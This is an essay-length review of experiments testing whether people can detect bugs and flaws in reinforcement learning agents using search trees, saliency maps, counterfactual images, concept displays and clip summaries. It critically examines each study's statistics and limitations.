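- They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the control group could jump around.

Because these differences came as a package, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

### About two bugs in ten

| | AAR/AI | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

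All three differences were statistically significant, though the difference in precision was only barely so (p = 0.046). The average AAR/AI participant submitted 13 reports and earned credit for 2.3 of the ten bugs, while the average control participant submitted six and earned credit for 0.8. Even with the procedure, participants missed more than three-quarters of the bugs on average, and about 11 of their 13 reports added nothing to their score.

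Recall doesn't measure exactly how many bugs a participant found, because the scoring gave partial credit. Each bug was worth two points, one for clicking on the right place and one for describing the problem correctly, with half a point for a partial description. A participant who clicked on all ten bugs but misunderstood every one would have a recall of 50%. Credit worth 2.3 bugs could therefore mean that someone fully identified two bugs or half-identified four or five.

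Precision could be low even if most of the reports were true. If a participant correctly reported the same bug three times, they earned credit once, and their precision was 33%. Reports of real problems that were not on the list earned nothing. The researchers had built the list from cases that were objectively wrong, such as violations of the game's rules, but they told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." A participant who followed that instruction and objected to the agent's strategy would have lost precision.

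AAR/AI participants labeled about 70 places with phrases such as "no problem" or "ignore this" to withdraw an earlier suspicion. The paper doesn't say whether the group's 435 reports include these places. If they do, removing them would raise the group's precision to roughly 21%, so most of the remaining reports would still not match a listed bug.

Going by recall, AAR/AI participants were about three times as likely as the others to find any particular bug (23.3% against 8.0%). Khanna and colleagues write that they were almost six times as likely, which overstates the result because it treats an odds ratio of 5.889 as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of finding a bug are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it.

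The difference probably comes from averaging over bugs, because a bug that almost nobody in the control group found has a very large odds ratio. Suppose 30% of the first group and 15% of the second find an easy bug, while 20% and 2% find a hard one. The odds ratios are 2.4 and 12.3, which average about seven. But the first group finds only about three times as many bugs overall, 25% compared with 8.5%.

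A safety team might find more bugs by having several people use the procedure separately. If each reviewer had a 23% chance of finding each bug, independently of the others, five reviewers would together find about 73% of the bugs. This estimate is optimistic, since people tend to miss the same hard bugs. Someone would also have to sort through about 66 reports, most of them repeats, strategic objections or mistakes.

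### What might have made the procedure work

AAR/AI participants made more reports than the control group, and their precision was also higher, which it should not have been if the extra reports were random. They also had higher recall both for wrong predictions of the next state (25.8% against 8.6%) and for wrong estimates of the chance of winning (20.8% against 7.5%). Each of the ten bugs was found by more AAR/AI participants than control participants.

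The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions. The paper doesn't give the times, so we can't tell how many bugs each group found per minute. The control group might have done better if the researchers had asked them to look for as long, although extra time brought no detectable gain in accuracy in the path-drawing experiment.

In the final questionnaire, the AAR/AI group did not report significantly more effort or time pressure than the control group. But 14 of the 65 participants didn't complete the questionnaire, and the comparison could have missed a modest difference in workload.

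Participants' reports suggest that many found bugs by checking sums. One wrote that "the total marines are 9 but it only shows 6". Another noticed that a base's health bar was low in one state and full in the next. Participants who used labels about counting, the game or the agent's predictions tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may have helped people see patterns. But people who found more bugs also had more to label, so the correlations are weak evidence that labels helped.

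The form also let participants mark a problem as "definitely" or "maybe" present, but the paper doesn't report whether the "definitely" reports were right more often. We therefore can't tell from this paper whether a reviewer's confidence would help a developer decide which reports to investigate first.

### Easier than a real review

All ten bugs came from the trained agent, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot tests could rarely find the natural versions. In one case, they changed the predicted state so that a lane held 21 marines when at most four were possible.

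The researchers exaggerated every bug except one, which they left at its natural size. In that bug, neither of two purchases affects the top lane, so the lane should look the same after either, but one map has one fewer marine. Nobody in the control group found it. One bug is too few to show that exaggeration made the others easier to find, and the researchers saw no relationship between how much a bug was exaggerated and how often people found it. Still, recall would probably have been lower if all the bugs had been their natural size.

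Participants also knew that the agent would lose and that their task was to find problems. A reviewer deciding whether to deploy an agent may instead expect it to be sound, and the first capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people can be too ready to approve. The search-tree experiment couldn't measure that tendency because it had no bug-free decisions for people to approve correctly.

The researchers had also done much of the search themselves. They chose two decisions that contained bugs and cut the tree down to a part that showed all of the bugs. In a real review, the reviewer would have to choose which of up to 40 decisions to open, and then which of thousands of predicted states to read. To help with this, Tabatabai and colleagues built a newer display with a timeline that shows where a base suddenly loses health or the agent's estimates start to swing, so that people can start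 there. They illustrate it with an imagined user but don't test whether it helps real users find more bugs.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) later applied the review procedure to human-AI teamwork. It describes a tool with replays from the human's and the agent's points of view, and a chat interface for questions. In its worked example, a person notices that an agent keeps chopping wood when there is already enough for a house, and asks which phase of its decision tree it was in. The person sees a failure first and then looks for the fault, whereas Khanna and colleagues took people straight to decisions with known faults.

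### Nobody worked without the tree

Both groups had the tree, so the experiment measures the value of the procedure, not the value of being able to read the agent's reasoning. Adding a group that only watched the game would not have solved this, because the listed bugs are in predictions that the game screen never displays, and that group could hardly have found any. A fairer test would ask people with and without the tree the same question about behaviour, such as which of the agent's decisions they would overrule.

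The nearest comparison is in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021). All 22 participants followed the review procedure, but half had a search tree that included predicted states. The other half had a one-level tree, which showed the agent's possible purchases and their estimated values but no predicted states. People with the fuller tree made nine bug reports that drew on the explanation, and people with the one-level tree made four.

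The reports also differed in kind. All four reports from the one-level group were objections to the agent's strategy, such as asking why it hadn't spent all its money. People with the fuller tree could also check a prediction against what happened next, and one wrote, "Prediction of marines was wrong." So a deeper tree seems to let people dispute the agent's reasoning as well as its choices.

This is weak evidence that the tree helps people find faults. Dodge and colleagues had no list of known bugs, so they couldn't calculate recall or precision. Their count of bug reports included remarks that the explanation was confusing. They counted only statements that drew on the explanation, which favored the group given more explanation. Participants had just two minutes to study each tree, and ten of the 21 with usable recordings only moved it around and zoomed in.

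An earlier study in the same paper also found that people could read too much into a tree. Some of its 11 participants were sure they understood the agent's long-term plan. One felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The agent looks only two rounds ahead, so the tree couldn't have shown a longer plan even if the agent had one.

### Four hours with the agent's developers

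People who know the agent well can find serious bugs without a list to guide them. In the 2021 case study by Lam and colleagues, three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers searched the agent's trees together for about four hours over several sessions. They started from 13 games the agent had lost.

They soon gave up on early decisions, where the agent's estimates were much the same for every purchase. They looked instead at moments just before its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, and at decisions where the estimates varied sharply from one purchase to another. There they found several kinds of fault:

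- The agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the game doesn't allow.
- It predicted two enemy immortals when the enemy had no building to produce them.
- It predicted different numbers of soldiers in a lane that neither player's purchase had affected.
- It predicted that its own base would be destroyed, but continued the game for another round and still gave itself a chance of winning.

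Because the developers knew about these faults, they could suggest fixes. For example, they thought the agent needed more training on situations where its bases were nearly destroyed, because a strong agent rarely gets into them.

The case study shows that experts can find faults in these trees, but it doesn't measure what share they find. Nobody knew how many faults there were, and the paper gives no total for those found. The five people had also built the agent or the software around it, so an outside auditor might need much longer. The study had no comparison group, and the five may have known from experience where a learned model was likely to go wrong.

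Once they had seen a base regain health, they stopped reading the trees and wrote a short script to look for the same mistake in every tree from six lost games. This may have been their most useful step. In four of the games, the script found the mistake shortly before the agent lost. Some of the predicted health gains were more than 10%, which could easily matter in a close game.

### Writing queries to search the tree

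Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, turned this idea into a tool called C4RL, short for "CheckList for reinforcement learning". A person writes a query that describes something the agent should never, or hardly ever, predict. The tool searches every stored tree from a game, counts the matches at each decision and highlights them. This query looks for an enemy base that gains more than five points of health:

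```
outputState.enemyHealthTop - inputState.enemyHealthTop > 5.0
```

The input state is the situation before a round, and the output state is the agent's prediction for the end of it. Other queries can check a single state, for example by looking for immortals without a building that produces them. People can also test symmetry. Swapping the top and bottom lanes should swap the predictions too, so the tool reruns the networks on the swapped states and compares the results.

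The agent's developers tried C4RL on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions from one state to the next.

| Impossible prediction | Matches |
|---|---|
| The enemy's top base gains health | 26,540 |
| The enemy's bottom base loses health with nobody to attack it | 6,311 |
| The agent's own top base gains health | 2,403 |
| The agent has immortals but no building for them | 663 |
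| The agent has banelings but no building for them | 2 |

The predictions in the top row make up about 26% of all transitions. No reader could have worked this out by opening trees one at a time. The counts also hint at causes. The agent buys banelings more often than immortals, so it has probably had more practice predicting them.

It is harder to tell how much these faults matter. The agent wins 80% to 90% of its games against other trained agents, even though about a quarter of its predictions in this game broke one basic rule. As in the made-up example above, many wrong predictions may leave the final choice unchanged. The developers could have corrected the impossible states, rerun the search and counted how many purchases changed, but the paper reports no such test.

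To see whether other people could write useful queries, the researchers recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but didn't know the game. Each two-hour session began with a 30-minute tutorial. The students spent the rest writing as many rules as they could, with a sheet of examples to help.

They wrote 126 rules, an average of 18 each. The researchers judged that 98 followed logically from the game and another 12 would usually hold, so a violation would be worth investigating. The remaining 16 rested on mistaken assumptions about the game and could have flagged correct predictions as bugs. About two-thirds of the usable rules were not adaptations of the examples. These included some forms the researchers hadn't thought of, though many were small variations on each other, such as the same rule for the top and bottom lanes.

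Of the rules, 87% were usable, but this figure isn't comparable with the 17.9% precision in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, because a usable rule reveals a bug only if the agent breaks it. The students found faults that the developers hadn't known about, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 110 usable rules the agent broke. The students also had training in AI, which the game players lacked, and no comparison group searched the trees by eye.

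C4RL works only if people can understand the states in the tree. Some agents, such as MuZero, plan with states that are lists of learned numbers, with no separate entry for a base's health or the number of marines. To write a rule about health for such an agent, someone would first have to work out where, if anywhere, the numbers represent it.

Some serious mistakes also break no rule. In the example Tabatabai and colleagues use to present their display, the agent predicts that the enemy will buy one immortal in the bottom lane, but the enemy buys nine marines there. The agent then spends its money on the top lane and later loses its bottom base. A query for impossible states would not flag that prediction or that purchase. A person would have to recognise the danger and decide that the agent should have defended the bottom lane.

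## Spotting flawed agents with saliency maps, altered images and concepts

The states in a search tree describe things such as bases and marines, so people can check them against the rules of the game. Many agents take in the pixels of a screen and output an action, with no readable steps in between. For these agents, researchers have tried to show people what the network's choice depends on. With some of these aids, people have picked out a flawed agent that they could not identify by watching it play, but only when the experimenters placed it beside a sound one.

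### How a saliency map is made

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps by blurring a small patch of a game frame, running the network on the blurred frame and measuring how much its output changed. Then they restored the frame and blurred the next patch. The size of the change sets the brightness of a coloured overlay at each spot. Their frames were 80 pixels square and they moved the blur five pixels at a time, so one map takes about 256 runs of the network.

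The output they measured is the set of raw scores that the network gives its actions before it converts them into probabilities:

```
brightness = ½ × sum over actions of (score before − score after)²
```

In this made-up example, the agent picks the action with the higher score.

| Patch blurred | Score for left | Score for right | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | |
| Ball | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
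| Paddle | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Empty corner | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The ball and the paddle are equally bright, but blurring the ball reverses the agent's choice, while blurring the paddle makes the original choice more likely. A patch can even be bright without affecting the choice at all. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, so if blurring a patch raised both scores by 1, the agent would behave the same way and the patch would still have a brightness of 1.0.

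A bright patch therefore shows where the agent gets its information, but not how it uses that information. Suppose a map for the highway car lights up a fast car approaching in the left lane. The agent may be waiting for that car to pass, or it may have learned to pull out in front of it, and the map could look the same in both cases. A map can expose an input that should matter but is dark, or one that is bright but shouldn't matter.

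### Agents that read the answer off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a fault of the second kind. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame to encode the move that a strong expert agent would probably make, and trained "overfit" agents to copy the expert from these frames. They trained control agents the same way but with random hint pixels, so these agents had to use the game itself. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. An overfit agent would presumably play badly as soon as the hints disappeared.

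The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Control agent (right) | Overfit agent (wrong) | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of right answers rose from 11 to 18. The paper reports no significance test, and readers can't run one without knowing how many people switched in each direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation if seven people switched to the right answer and nobody switched away from it (p ≈ 0.016), but it is still plausible if ten switched to it and three switched away (p ≈ 0.09). No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may also account for some of the gain.

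With the saliency maps, 21 students named the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information. At least three of them must still not have chosen the control agent as more robust, so noticing what an agent depends on evidently doesn't always lead people to judge that dependence a flaw.

This fault is very well suited to a saliency map because the hint pixels have a fixed place on the screen and no legitimate use. The students also had a sound agent for comparison. The researchers' own work on a weak Ms. Pacman agent is closer to real debugging. The agent kept failing to avoid ghosts, and its maps showed that it wasn't tracking them. The researchers then looked at the reward and noticed that it included no penalty for being caught. This is a plausible cause of the failure, but they don't report retraining the agent with a penalty to see whether it improved.

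### Saliency, reward bars, both or neither

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars. Their agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of the map at each decision. It valued each attack by separately estimating six kinds of future points, such as gains from destroying an enemy fort and losses from damage to a friendly one, and adding them up. Reward bars display these separate estimates.

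The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none was a computer science major or had taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a rubric.

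People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but saliency maps did not (p = 0.086).

Eight of the 124 participants also described a bug they had not been asked to find. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, which the researchers called "paranoia". During training it had sometimes attacked at random, and its estimates still included the penalties for those attacks, although it no longer made such attacks once trained. All eight participants had seen reward bars. If half of the participants saw the bars, about one in eight of those who saw them described the bug.

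The bars showed the exaggerated penalty directly, which a map of important objects could not do. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight people would come from the groups that saw them is below 1%, but the researchers singled out this result after reading the answers, so it needs to be replicated. The matching result for saliency maps is much weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when close to death, ten had seen saliency maps, and a split at least that favourable to saliency would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

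Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. On two decisions, no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. On three others, people with both aids did worst and people with neither did best. The group with both aids also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) had found that maps of important objects and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting how an agent would play Pacman. In the later study by Towers and colleagues, people using saliency maps did no better than chance at identifying an agent's goal.

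### Stories that experiments did not bear out

A saliency map doesn't show the rule an agent follows, so viewers have to infer it. Greydanus and colleagues did so for a strong Pong agent whose map was bright on its own paddle and dark almost everywhere else, including on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent and was not robust. They may well be right, but they could have checked by changing the opponent.

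Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers seldom make such checks. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims went beyond describing where the agent was "focusing" and offered an explanation of its behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be difficult to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

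They then tested three stories of their own in versions of Atari games that let them change the game's state instead of blurring its pixels. They repeated the tests with three methods of making saliency maps.

- In Breakout, the gap in a partly broken wall was bright, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a gap in another position should be about as bright. It became dimmer when they moved the bricks left and brighter when they moved them right.
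- In Amidar, a maze game, enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the brightness barely changed.
- Also in Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the brightness of the score followed much the same pattern.

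The last result is partly a success for saliency, because the score did affect the agent's play and a reviewer would want to know that. But the map did not show how the agent used the score, or which changes to it would do the most harm.

The Breakout test measured how bright the moved gap was on the saliency map and did not check whether the agent sent the ball there. It shows that a bright gap is poor evidence of aiming, but the agent may still have aimed at the new gap.

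The best reply to Atrey and colleagues comes from the older hint-pixel experiment. The researchers knew what the overfit agents depended on, and the maps distinguished those agents from the control agents in all three games tested. Atrey and colleagues could accept this, since they conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but should be followed by an experiment. More recent work has not gone far beyond that position. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps with reinforcement learning agents as mainly exploratory, and its authors know of only two earlier studies that analysed the maps systematically. The students who judged the Breakout agents could not run a follow-up experiment, so they had to choose between explanations by looking at the maps alone.

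### Redrawing the screen

An altered image, which researchers call a counterfactual state, reveals a little more of the agent's rule for choosing actions. It shows how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently, as in "if this alien were gone, the agent would move right".

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained one network to compress a game frame while discarding information that would reveal the agent's action. A second network then redrew the frame from the compressed version and a new set of action probabilities that favoured a different action.

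They tested the images on 60 people who were not machine learning experts. The participants had to find a flawed Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. This agent scored about as well as a normal one. The researchers had rejected other kinds of blindness because they were too easy to spot from the agent's play.

Participants watched a video of each agent and were told that one had malfunctioning sensors. They said which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a tally of their ticks, they answered the first two questions again. Half of the participants saw the redrawn images, while the rest saw real frames from a store of 25 million, chosen because the agent's internal response to them was similar but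 its action was different. Both groups also saw the changed areas highlighted.

| | Redrawn images: before | After | Real frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Named the fault | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The paper claims in one passage that both groups improved significantly at picking the flawed agent, but the number of people who picked it fell with real frames. The second group followed the same steps, so repetition can't explain the first group's improvement. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and people found them confusing.

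Nobody named the fault after watching the videos, although 36 people had picked the right agent and a quarter of them should have named it by guessing. Most people probably assumed that an agent could hardly play without seeing its own ship. The redrawn images overcame that assumption because the flawed agent's ship stayed in the same place in every image. The tally must have helped too, since several participants credited it, and one said it had corrected a mistaken theory about the barriers.

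This is a strong result, and the 18 people who named the ship located a fault as well as spotting a bad agent. But they knew that there was exactly one malfunction, that it was in the sensors, and that it involved one of four objects. The researchers also chose a setting for the flawed agent's images that made the changes easy to see, which a reviewer couldn't do without knowing which agent was flawed.

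The images were also less faithful than they looked. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) fed images made with this method back to the same two agents. Only 17% or 18% of them produced the intended action, about what a random choice among six actions would give. The test may be somewhat harsh, because the agents received one still image repeated four times instead of four successive frames. Olson is one of the paper's authors, so the criticism doesn't come only from competing researchers. People had still used these images to find a real fault in an agent, because the clue was that its ship never changed. If an agent could see its ship but used the information badly, the images might contain no such clue.

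### Agents with different goals

Huber and colleagues developed a method whose images produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time. They also gave people a harder task. They trained three Pacman agents on different rewards. The first used the game's normal score, which gives many points for eating blue ghosts. The second earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. None of the agents was defective, so participants couldn't just look for an object that an agent ignored.

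For each agent, participants saw five frames and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They averaged 0.8 right out of three with plain frames, 1.18 with images made by the 2021 method and 1.65 with the new images, which did significantly better than the other two. The researchers excluded seven of the 30 people who saw the new images and nobody who saw plain frames, partly because they dropped participants who never looked at an altered image. If those seven had averaged only 0.8, the average for the new images would still have been about 1.45.

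This understanding didn't help people choose between agents. They had to say which of two agents would survive longer and which would score more points, and neither kind of altered image made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that people didn't know Pacman well enough to judge which strategy suited which goal. Participants also rated the plain frames more satisfying than the 2021 images (3.77 versus 3.20 out of 5), though they had understood less with the plain frames.

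*ACTER* (2024) tested debugging more directly. It showed non-experts examples of car crashes on a simulated highway, with explanations that changed the car's earlier actions instead of the picture. People rated these explanations as more useful and actionable than ones without such alternatives, but the explanations did not make them better at diagnosing or correcting the failure. The paper notes that participants had to reason about a chain of events, whereas earlier studies had shown one state at a time.

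New methods still appear without such tests. *SAFE-RL* (2024) produces altered images of highway driving and Atari games but leaves a user study outside its scope. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says researchers have applied counterfactual methods for these agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. This overlooks the highway simulations, although those are also simple.

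### Correcting a driver's wrong belief

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on a real car. The team, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, replaced the final layer of a network that scores 146 possible paths. The new layers rate how well a situation fits concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", then score each path from those ratings alone. A screen in the car shows the ratings as percentages.

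On closed courses, the explanations contradicted an experienced safety driver three times:

- The car stopped near a pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The display indicated that the car was close to other vehicles.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the cyclist rating stayed below 1%. The network had in fact chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate safety system had stopped the car.

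The driver and researchers tested the first two explanations. The car set off once they moved it away from the parked vehicles, but it still stopped in the same place after they removed the cone. Atrey and colleagues had recommended this kind of experiment. In the third case, the driver became more cautious and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds, which a later analysis justified.

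The team then showed videos of these events to 120 people online. Half received the car's explanation, and half read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it, a very large difference (d = 1.58). But 3.37 is not far below the midpoint of 4, so many people who saw the explanation doubted the driver's belief without firmly rejecting it.

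Participants did not have to find a fault, or even notice that anything was wrong. The researchers selected the puzzling events, showed participants an explanation that gave another cause, and asked about the belief that this explanation contradicted. Kenny and colleagues chose not to ask whether people agreed with the correct cause, because the explanation had practically given away the answer. But asking about the wrong cause has much the same problem, because someone who believes whatever the display shows will reject the driver's theory without understanding the car any better.

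The researchers left a fourth event out of their main results. In it, the car braked for no visible reason, and the explanation again indicated a stopped vehicle. Further analysis found that the real cause was a failure in the part of the system that proposes paths. The explanation still shifted people's ratings significantly, as it had in the other three events.

The display could easily mislead people in other ways. In tests on recorded driving, only about 10% of the situations that the network labelled "close to another vehicle" belonged in that category. Kenny and colleagues reply that a mistaken rating can still be the true reason for the car's action, because the network chooses its path from the ratings. That is true of the phantom vehicle beside the cone, but not of the stop near the pick-up zone, where the ratings came from a version of the system that ran alongside the original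 network and had no effect on the driving.

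## Judging agents from selected clips of their behaviour

The display in the self-driving study explained one stop at a time. People can judge an agent as a whole by watching it, but most of a long recording is dull, and they may give up before anything important happens. A trajectory summary is a short selection of clips meant to show what the agent is like. Well-chosen clips have helped people pick the better of two game-playing agents. However, a standard way of choosing clips relies on the agent's own estimates of which moments matter, so it can leave out the agent's worst mistake.

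### How HIGHLIGHTS picks clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote an algorithm that looks for states where the choice of action makes the most difference. It uses the agent's own values Q(s, a), the total reward it expects after taking action a in state s. A state's importance is the gap between the best and worst of these values:

```
I(s) = max over actions of Q(s, a) − min over actions of Q(s, a)
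```

For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, VIPER weights states by this same quantity when it trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's network.

In the experiments, the algorithm ran each agent through 50 games and kept the five most important states it reached, with a minimum interval between them so that the clips wouldn't overlap. Each clip was 40 states long, with 29 states before the important one and 10 after it, so viewers could see how the agent got into the situation and what happened after its choice.

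Suppose the highway car has three actions and ignores traffic approaching from behind. The summary has room for two clips, and the agent's values (made up here) are as follows.

| State | Keep speed | Move left | Brake | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 | 49 | 48 | 2 |
| Lorry close ahead, left lane clear | 10 | 48 | 44 | 38 |
| Another car cuts in ahead | 5 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Lorry far ahead, fast car closing on the left | 45 | 46 | 44 | 2 |

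HIGHLIGHTS picks the second and third states, so the viewer sees the car overtake a lorry and brake for another driver, both sensibly. In the fourth state, the car pulls out in front of the fast car. If the true value of moving left there is 5, the true gap is 45 − 5 = 40, the largest of the four. But the agent estimates that value at 46. This error causes the crash and also makes the state look no more important than an empty road, so HIGHLIGHTS leaves it out of the summary.

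The viewer might still see the crash if it happened just before or after one of the selected states. HIGHLIGHTS can also show a fault if the agent assigns widely different values to its possible actions and still chooses wrongly. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may not pick out the states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the values of several agents.

They also point out that the measure depends on the available actions. If the car could swerve into a barrier at any time, every state would have one disastrous action, and even the empty road would look important.

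Another weakness is that the five most important states may be nearly identical. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old one only if the new one is more important. This leaves room for less important states that look different.

### Choosing the better Pacman player

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants saw clips of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents whenever they chose the better agent.

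In the first experiment, 40 people from Mechanical Turk compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of the agent's play. They chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either of the others. The paper gives the percentages only in a chart, but the odds of choosing correctly were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, for example, they would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

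People did much worse with the opening clips than with HIGHLIGHTS (an odds ratio of 12.09 in favour of HIGHLIGHTS). The opening clips were especially misleading about the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. The strongest agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some people expected it to be caught soon. A reviewer who watches an agent from the start until they run out of time could make the same mistake.

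The second experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the basic version and random clips, with 48 new participants. Random clips again did worst. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which shows more varied clips, improved on the basic version only when participants compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair. Participants often explained their choice between these two by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Much of the advantage may therefore depend on one clip, which another run of the algorithm might not have selected.

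In the second experiment, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but reported about the same confidence. Amir and Amir suspect that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

The task was also easy to do from clips, because an agent's general skill affects most of its play and almost any lively moment gives some evidence of it. But a fault that appears once in 50 games could be missing from all five clips, even if the agent's values were accurate.

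Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether saliency maps add anything to such clips. Participants saw either important or randomly chosen states, with or without an overlay showing what the agent attended to. People who saw the important states understood the agents significantly better. The overlays made no significant difference in most comparisons, though some evidence suggested they helped people work out what information an agent relied on. This agrees with the strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues, which found stronger evidence for reward bars than for saliency maps. Given the disappointing result for saliency maps, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) paired clips with reward bars instead, because the bars show values that the agent actually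 uses to choose its actions.

### Letting people ask for clips

A viewer who suspects a particular fault may want clips that no general measure of importance would select. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool that lets people request them. The user chooses from drop-down menus how a clip should begin, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, they can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The tool turns this into a formula of linear temporal logic:

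```
(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4)
```

It then searches a library of recordings and shows up to four matching clips at a time. Users never have to read or write the formula.

Amitai and colleagues first gave 40 people with no training in logic six multiple-choice questions on matching queries to clips or descriptions. On four of them, about 90% answered correctly, while guessing would give 25%. This shows that people could use the menus, but not that they could find anything wrong with an agent.

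In the second study, the researchers did ask about a fault. They combined two agents to control one car. The first drove normally until the car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. The second then took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two clips of the switch. The researchers told them that the car was trying to collide with others and asked what triggered the change. Eight students then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT, while the other five used 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

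Participants earned three points for an exact final answer and one point for a partly correct one. They earned two points for a first answer that included the exact trigger among several guesses. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) list each person's scores in a longer account of the study.

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 5 |
| Exact trigger among first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
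| Average score, first guesses | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average score, final answer | 1.88 | 1.40 |

The final scores are weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better than HIGHLIGHTS. If the two tools were equally good, the correct answers would favour ASQ-IT at least this much about 32% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group had also made better guesses before using the clips to test them.

Three of the five students in that group had the exact trigger among their guesses but gave it up for a vaguer one. To tell whether the trigger is "in lane 2 and above another car" or just "above another car", a person needs to see the car driving normally while above another one in a different lane. An algorithm that selects high-stakes moments is unlikely to pick such an uneventful one, and participants complained that its clips tended to show near-crashes without always including the trigger. One explained that even 100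 more videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute".

People using ASQ-IT could search for uneventful moments. One student searched for clips of the car above another in lane 2, then above another in any lane, and then in lane 2 whether or not it was above another car. They settled on the correct trigger and became more confident in it. The researchers judged that six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their confidence in a justified direction, but so did four of the five people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. The study therefore gives no evidence that querying improves calibration.

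The task suited the tool unusually well, because both parts of the trigger were options in its menus. The menus had no way to specify the car's speed or its distance from other cars, which people in the first study had asked for. If the second agent had taken over above a certain speed, no query could have isolated the cause. Participants also knew there was a trigger and had seen the failure twice before they began searching. In a real review, someone would first have to notice that the car sometimes tried to hit other cars.

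### Has an update made the agent better?

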